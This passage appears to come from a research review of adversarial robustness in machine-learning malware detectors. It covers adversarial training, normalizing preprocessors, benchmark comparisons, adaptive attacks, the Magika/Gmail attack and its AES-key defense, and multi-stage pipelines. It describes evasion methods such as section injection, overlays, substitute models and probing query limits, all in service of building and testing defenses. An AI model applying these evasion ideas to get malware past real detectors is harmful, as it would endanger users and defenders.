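Adversarial training requires examples of attacks, but no rule about where the attacker will act. Gibert and colleagues report that Keane Lucas and other researchers trained raw-byte detectors in 2023 on weakened versions of three attacks: replacing instructions with equivalent ones, displacing code, and appending bytes. This training doesn't guarantee that the detectors will withstand those attacks at full strength or new ones.

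Training is also slow because the defender has to keep generating working variants of real programs. The fastest method in that work took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months.

Preprocessing can reduce this work by removing the simple attacks first. Lucas and colleagues had already found that zeroing everything outside the code sections counters appended bytes. A defender who does this can spend the training time on rewritten instructions instead. Wang and colleagues' best malware detector took a similar approach, merging equivalent API calls and training only against added calls.

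Training takes less computation for models that use lists of features. Gimenez and colleagues added 1,033 altered samples to the training data of a random forest that uses the EMBER features. The share of its verdicts that withstood their attacks rose from 81% to about 95%, with no loss of AUC. They got better results when they used the same samples to find and discard every feature whose value an attack had lowered. No attack succeeded against the resulting random forest, and its AUC fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. But the altered samples and the test attacks came from the same software package, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

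MalPurifier, a defense for Android malware detectors, trains a neural network to turn the features of an altered app back into those of the original, then passes the result to an ordinary detector. Because the cleaning is learned, it could undo changes for which nobody has written a rule. However, nothing ensures that the network produces the same output for an original app and its altered version, so MalPurifier lacks the guarantee that a shared normal form provides. It also lacks a proof, which chunk voting has, that it can withstand up to a certain number of changes.

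### Thirty detectors on the same data

Most of these results come from different datasets and attacks, which makes the defenses hard to compare. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data, about 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier. Each detector received four scores between 0 and 1:

- Accuracy is the F1 score on files from the same period.
- Stability is the average F1 score on files dated from 2019 to 2022.
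- Robustness is the average detection rate under attack, across different amounts of changed content.
- Speed depends on the time needed to classify a file without a graphics card.

The attackers altered 5,000 unpacked malware samples in three ways. They overwrote the DOS header, inserted up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, or used GAMMA to inject 5 to 50 sections from benign programs. GAMMA had no size penalty, so some files grew by several megabytes. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times.

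The table shows some of the results. BBDnn is a raw-byte network that reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file. The overall score is the average of the other four scores.

| Detector | Overall | Accuracy | Stability | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, chunk voting | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
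| BBDnn, randomized deletion | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| MalConv, chunk voting | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MalConv, randomized deletion | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Image model | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The feature-based trees came first overall and had the highest scores for accuracy, stability and robustness. The best certified detector, BBDnn with chunk voting, came third. Randomized deletion ranked low mainly because it classifies 100 copies of every file, which is slow. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the overall score, BBDnn with randomized deletion rose from 22nd place to fourth.

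Chunk voting made both BBDnn and MalConv less robust, the opposite of what Gibert and colleagues had found for MalConv. This happened even though the certified detectors had an easier test, facing only files designed to fool other detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Several researchers worked on both studies, so a bias against chunk voting is an unlikely explanation.

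The size of the attacks is a more likely explanation. Several megabytes of benign content can outvote almost any malware sample, and the certificates did not cover additions that large. Ponte and colleagues also give an example chunk size of 32,768 bytes, 64 times the size in the earlier MalConv test. Larger chunks give each file fewer votes, so small files are easier to outvote.

BBDnn's high robustness score may be largely due to its short input. It reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, so sections injected after that point can't affect its verdict. But it also can't detect malicious code there, and an attacker might exploit this by putting a large benign section first. The benchmark didn't test that attack.

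The EMBER trees' score of 0.80 needs similar caution, because an average over many attacks and sizes can hide a serious weakness against one of them. In the earlier GAMMA experiment, section injection reduced an EMBER model's detection rate to between 14% and 57%. Ponte and colleagues also left out adversarial training because of the computation it requires, and none of the 30 detectors was monotonic or used the cleaning steps covered earlier. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether removal or insensitivity works better.

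### Choosing a method for each region

Removal is better for overlays that the program doesn't read, filler bytes in the DOS header, and empty gaps. It works against any amount of added content, whereas chunk voting fails once the attacker adds about as much content as the original file holds. It also lets the model keep using benign features elsewhere in the file, which a fully monotonic model can't do. Removing header fields that carry useful evidence may still reduce accuracy too much.

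For injected sections and added imports, a monotonic model is safer than a normalizer that has to infer what the program needs. Abusnaina and colleagues built a graph model that takes a related approach, describing each section separately so that a new section can't change the description of an old one. Chunk voting is an option for raw-byte detectors if the defender can also limit the size of the added content.

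Attacks that replace functions or rewrite instructions require another defense, because they remove features as well as adding them. If the defender knows which versions of the code are interchangeable, a normalizer can convert them to a single form. Otherwise, adversarial training may help, but it offers no guarantee.

A defender can combine these methods by cleaning the file first and passing the result to a monotonic model. The guarantee then holds only if added content never causes the cleaning step to discard part of the original program. CASHEWS, the JavaScript preprocessor, doesn't meet this condition when it passes on only the three highest-ranked units of a large file. An attacker could add three harmless units that rank above the malicious one, so the model wouldn't receive the malicious unit at all.

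## What happens when the attacker knows the preprocessing?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs and tests the attack against the full defense, including its preprocessing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker should start only after the defender has settled every detail. If the defender later changes the defense, someone has to attack the new version too.

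Testing a new normalizer only against old attacks shows little about how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such tests "of very limited utility" because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defenses, and those attacks may fail against a new defense for reasons an attacker could easily fix.

*MissClick* (2026) gives an example from outside malware, an attack on models that find where to click in a screenshot. Slightly blurring the altered images, or compressing them as JPEGs, cut the attack's success rate against one model from about 75% to under 21%. But the attacker did not account for blurring or compression when computing the changes, and the paper says the result does not establish robustness against an attacker who does.

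### Computing the score after normalization

Without a normalizer, the attacker looks for the added content t that minimizes f(φ(h(z, t))), the malware score of the altered program. With a normalizer N, an adaptive attacker minimizes

f(φ(N(h(z, t))))

so only changes that survive the cleaning can lower the score.

Suppose a malicious program scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5. Without normalization, adding a certain overlay lowers the score to 0.3, and injecting a certain section lowers it to 0.4. An attacker who doesn't account for the normalizer chooses the overlay, but the normalizer deletes it and the score returns to 0.9. A tester who tried only this attack would report that the defense works. An adaptive attacker tests each change with the normalizer running and finds that the overlay doesn't lower the score. They choose the injected section instead, which the normalizer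 doesn't remove, and the program evades detection with a score of 0.4.

A failed attack search can make a normalizer look more effective than it is. Some attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the detector's score. A normalizer that deletes or overwrites bytes according to fixed rules may provide no useful gradient, even when other changes would survive normalization. The tester then needs an attack that works without gradients.

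Researchers have often overestimated their own defenses in this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds that it is hard to tell when a test attack is too weak.

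A normalizer is easier to test because the tester can directly compare its output on the changed input, N(h(z, t)), with its output on the original, N(z). If the two are identical, the change can't affect the verdict, so the tester needs to run a search only on changes that make the outputs differ.

### Method, settings and secret keys

An attacker may know a defender's method but not its settings. For example, the attacker may know that the detector sanitizes headers but not which fields it sanitizes. A defender can also control the preprocessing with a secret key, a random value that the defender can replace if it leaks. Security engineers usually assume that attackers know everything except the key. A true normal form needs no key, because its guarantee holds even if the defender publishes the normalizer.

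A detector's settings are hard to keep secret because attackers can often infer them from its verdicts. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, studied defenses that switch between several models or regularly replace them. One of these, Morphence, replaces its models after a certain number of queries. Rashid and Such submitted the same sample thousands of times, noted when the verdict changed, and estimated the limit at about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows the limit can finish the attack before the models change.

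They also compared two attackers who see only the detector's verdicts. One queries the detector directly. The other trains a substitute model on the detector's answers, attacks the substitute, and hopes the result transfers to the detector. Direct queries succeeded on average for 72% and 90% of samples on two Android datasets and 69% on Sleipnir, the Windows dataset that Wang and colleagues used. The transfer attacks averaged 56%, 50% and 13% on the same datasets, although these figures include some weaker strategies.

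Applying the same set of changes to many samples worked much less often. Average success rates were 20% and 3% on the Android datasets and 5% on Sleipnir. Rashid and Such counted only sets of changes that had turned up more than once in an attack tailored to individual samples, so a search for reusable changes might have done better. All these attacks altered lists of features, not the programs themselves.

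### How image scaling created an attack

Preprocessing can create a vulnerability for attackers to exploit. Image classifiers usually need pictures of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so a program shrinks larger ones first. The simplest method copies single pixels at regular intervals. For a picture of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, it uses only one pixel in every hundred.

An attacker can therefore take a photograph of a cat and replace just those pixels with pixels from a photograph of a dog. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier receives a picture of a dog. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this would work even if the classifier resisted all ordinary adversarial examples.

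The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final image size. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains that common software offers few options, so a handful of attempts can be enough to find the right ones. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports successful attacks on image services that kept these details hidden, including those from Microsoft Azure and Baidu.

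Quiring and colleagues traced the problem to scaling methods that use pixels unevenly, and their defense cleans exactly the pixels that the method will use. The defense withstood adaptive attackers in their tests. They could analyze the problem fully because a scaling algorithm is far simpler than a neural network.

A malware normalizer also determines what the model receives. A normalizer might delete working code in the rare files that Windows maps into memory whole, and a better model can't make up for that. But a defender can inspect a normalizer's rules, like those of a scaling algorithm, and find and correct this kind of error.

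### A production system with a secret key

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a neural network in the system that checks Gmail attachments. Magika identifies a file's type so that the system can send the file to a suitable scanner. If it misclassifies a malicious PDF as another kind of file, the PDF scanner may never receive it, and the attacker can succeed without fooling a malware detector.

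Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail used the same version, so an attacker could calculate which bytes mattered most. Nasr and colleagues changed only bytes that the file format leaves free, such as those in comments and metadata. In tests on seven formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what it reads.

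The 90% refers to misidentified files, not to malware that reached an inbox. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent one malicious PDF through the whole system, and Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and also had to get past other checks, including rules based on file extensions. The demonstration shows that fooling Magika can help defeat the full system, but not how often it does.

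Nasr and colleagues then looked for a version of Magika that Google could keep private. Retraining the model with different random choices reduced the attack's success rate to 35% when the attacker had one substitute model and changed 10 bytes. Attackers who trained more substitutes and fooled them all at once reversed most of that drop.

Secretly changing which parts of a file Magika reads also helped only for a while. An attacker could train substitute models using up to 4,096 guesses about which parts it read, raising the success rate above 90%. Sending Magika test files and observing how it classified them narrowed the guesses and saved computation. Adversarial training protected against small changes, but it lowered Magika's accuracy from 99% to 97% when the training covered 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered 15-byte changes.

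The defense that worked best uses AES, a standard encryption method. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key. The defender trains the model on scrambled files and scrambles each new file the same way. Normal AES repeats its scrambling step at least ten times, which would hide nearly all the patterns the model needs. Nasr and colleagues applied the step only once because accuracy dropped with more repetitions.

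An attacker who doesn't know the key has to train a substitute model with a different one. The real key scrambles byte changes differently, so a change that pushes the substitute toward the wrong answer usually doesn't do the same to the target. Guessing the key is impractical because even the shortest AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. In the test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes with different keys and still succeeded only about 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has added it to Gmail.

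This defense does not put files into a normal form. Write E(x) for the scrambled version of file x under a fixed key. Encryption has to be reversible, so

if x ≠ x′, then E(x) ≠ E(x′)

whereas a normalizer has to give x and x′ the same output when they differ only in a free region. Every byte that the attacker changes among the 1,536 still affects the model's input. Without the key, the attacker just can't calculate the effect in advance.

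The attacker can still measure the effect of a change by querying the real system. Nasr and colleagues report that attacks made directly on the target succeed more often than attacks transferred from another model. Their appendix describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, but they report no success rate for this attack against the AES defense. They acknowledge that changing many bytes, even at random, can fool the defended model, and that the defense fails against anyone who obtains both the key and the model.

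A defender could clean the free regions first and then scramble the result with a key. The cleaning would cancel the changes it covers, no matter who the attacker is, and the key would make the remaining changes harder to plan.

### A defense that looked strong on Android

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) re-tested eight Android detectors in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. One was PAD-SMA, which its designers had tested against 15 attacks, none of which succeeded more than 16.55% of the time.

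PAD-SMA combines a malware detector with a second model that looks for signs of tampering. If x′ is the altered app, f the malware detector, g the tampering score and τ the limit on that score, the attacker needs both

f(x′) = benign and g(x′) ≤ τ

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack for detectors that represent apps as lists of ones and zeros. It succeeded 3.32% of the time when it ignored the second model and 94.56% of the time when it took both models into account. It needed to change fewer than 10 features in 36.34% of cases. The defense failed even though it was strict enough to flag about 10% of unaltered benign apps.

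The new attack explains only part of the difference. Two older attacks also succeeded about 80% of the time after Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tuned them, let them run for up to 10,000 steps, and improved how the attacks rounded fractional changes to ones and zeros. The earlier figure of 16.55% therefore seems to reflect both weak testing and the lack of a specialized attack.

The experiment changed feature lists without rebuilding the apps, so some of the changes may be impossible in working malware. It didn't test a normalizer either, but weak attacks could also make a normalizer's heuristic parts look stronger than they are.

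### Does evading one stage evade the whole system?

In the Gmail attack, Magika chose the scanner, so one mistake could send a file to the wrong one. In other systems, a file that evades one stage goes on to the next. Ponte and colleagues built OBELISK to study this kind of system on Windows malware. OBELISK checks a file against 236 signatures, then scores it with decision trees that use EMBER features, and finally runs it in an emulator and classifies its behavior.

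In the standard version, every file that the first two stages don't flag or recognize as a known Windows file goes to the emulator. This takes over four seconds per file on average. Faster versions skip the emulator when the static model is confident. If p is the static model's estimate of the probability that a file is malware, they use a small number δ as follows:

- If p ≤ δ, the file is benign.
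- If p ≥ 1 − δ, the file is malware.
- Otherwise, the emulator stage decides.

The largest δ in the experiment was about 0.037. At that setting, an attacker who lowers a file's score to 0.2 still has to evade the emulator, but one who lowers it to 0.03 has evaded the whole system.

The researchers altered 700 malware samples by adding benign sections or overlays. They compared attackers who knew OBELISK's signatures, its static model, both, or neither. In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Signatures can catch altered files because the added content sometimes contains byte patterns that match a rule. An attacker who has the rules can choose content that does not match them.

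The last stage helped only when it had enough training data. The version trained on the fewest emulator reports, 3,373 instead of 67,611, stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two stages. Attacks also slowed the system by making it send more files to the emulator, and Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit this to overload the system.

A real attacker might do better than these results suggest. The researchers designed their changes against the early stages and then tried them on the full system, because running the emulator at every step of a search would have taken too long. They did not attack the emulator stage directly, and none of the versions included a normalizer.

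### What to do with files that fail

OBELISK's results leave out files that the system could not process, but a working product has to label them as benign or malware. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this choice matters in an earlier system with signatures, two static models and an emulator. About a fifth of the files caused an error at some stage and were not flagged by any other stage. The table shows the results of labeling these files benign and of labeling them malware.

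| Dataset | Files with unresolved errors | Malware detected, errors benign → errors malware | Benign files flagged, errors benign → errors malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 94% → 97% | 4.1% → 38% |
| Second | 20% | 89% → 96% | 6.4% → 26% |

The researchers recommend labeling these files benign because most of them are, and labeling them malware produces far too many false alarms. But the recommendation is based on accidental errors, and an attacker who can cause errors deliberately would benefit from it. Some malware already benefits. In the second dataset, the system detected 52% of keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) under the recommended rule and 81% when it counted errors as malware.

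Most of the errors came from the emulator. Failures to extract the EMBER features are closer to what a normalizer would face, and they affected 5.4% of files in the first dataset but only 0.036% in the second. For the EMBER model alone, counting these failures as malware raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 12% in the first dataset and from 0.28% to 0.36% in the second. A defender would have to measure this increase on its own files before deciding to flag everything the normalizer can't parse.

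SLIFER avoids some of the problem by sending a file that fails at one stage to the next. One of its static models is MalConv, which needs no parsing. A defender could send files that fail normalization to a similar model trained on unnormalized files. CASHEWS keeps the original code when it can't slice a file safely, which preserves evidence but also lets an attacker disable the slicing.

### Training attackers and detectors against each other

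A defender can also run adaptive attacks during training. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on EMBER features and attacked it with MAB-Malware, a program that searches for effective combinations of edits. They added the successful samples to the training data, retrained the detector and attacked it again, repeating the cycle three to five times.

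The table shows how often altered malware from three families evaded detection.

| Malware family | Original detector | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Retraining the detector once barely helped with DCRat because the attacker found other edits that worked. Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining made those edits fail too. A defender who had tested the once-retrained detector only on the first set of altered files could have missed that other edits still evaded it.

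The final figures are based on too little data to be as strong as they look. Each family had only 500 samples, half of them benign. The percentages for Strab are consistent with one evasion of the final detector among 53 malicious test files. If so, the average of 3,118 queries per successful attack, up from 31 originally, comes from that single file. For Mokes and DCRat, finding no evasions among about 50 files is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%.

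Each detector also had to recognize only one malware family, and the same attack program produced both the training and test samples. An attacker with a different set of edits might do much better.

### What a convincing test of a normalizer would include

The tester should give the attacker the entire finished normalizer, including its rules for files it can't parse. If the defense uses a key, the tester should report results for attackers who have the key and for those who don't.

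The tester should take each change that the normalizer is supposed to cancel, apply it to thousands of files, and count how often the cleaned version differs from the cleaned original. This test needs no model and no search. It might have explained why random gap bytes appeared to fool the fully cleaned EMBER model in the experiment by Abusnaina and colleagues.

Next, the tester should search for changes that survive cleaning, using the score after cleaning as a guide. The search must include changes that the normalizer doesn't cover, since these caused most of the loss in the authorship experiment. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the best one for each sample. If two attacks each evade detection on 30 of 100 samples, with no overlap, the attacker's success rate is 60%. The tester should also run the same attacks without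 the normalizer, to show that they work, and increase the number of queries until the success rate levels off.

To test for reusable transformations, the tester should search for a recipe with the normalizer in place, apply it unchanged to new samples, and check that the altered programs still work.

An evaluation should include some attacks on the normalizer itself, using files that make it crash, exceed its time limit or delete working code. The results should include these files, labeled as the real system would label them.

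The tester also has to measure how much the cleaning reduces accuracy on unaltered files, at a false positive rate low enough for practical use. The benign files should come from many developers and include installers, packed programs and signed software. If the normalizer will be part of a larger system, the tester should also run the attacks against that system and record which stage stops each file.
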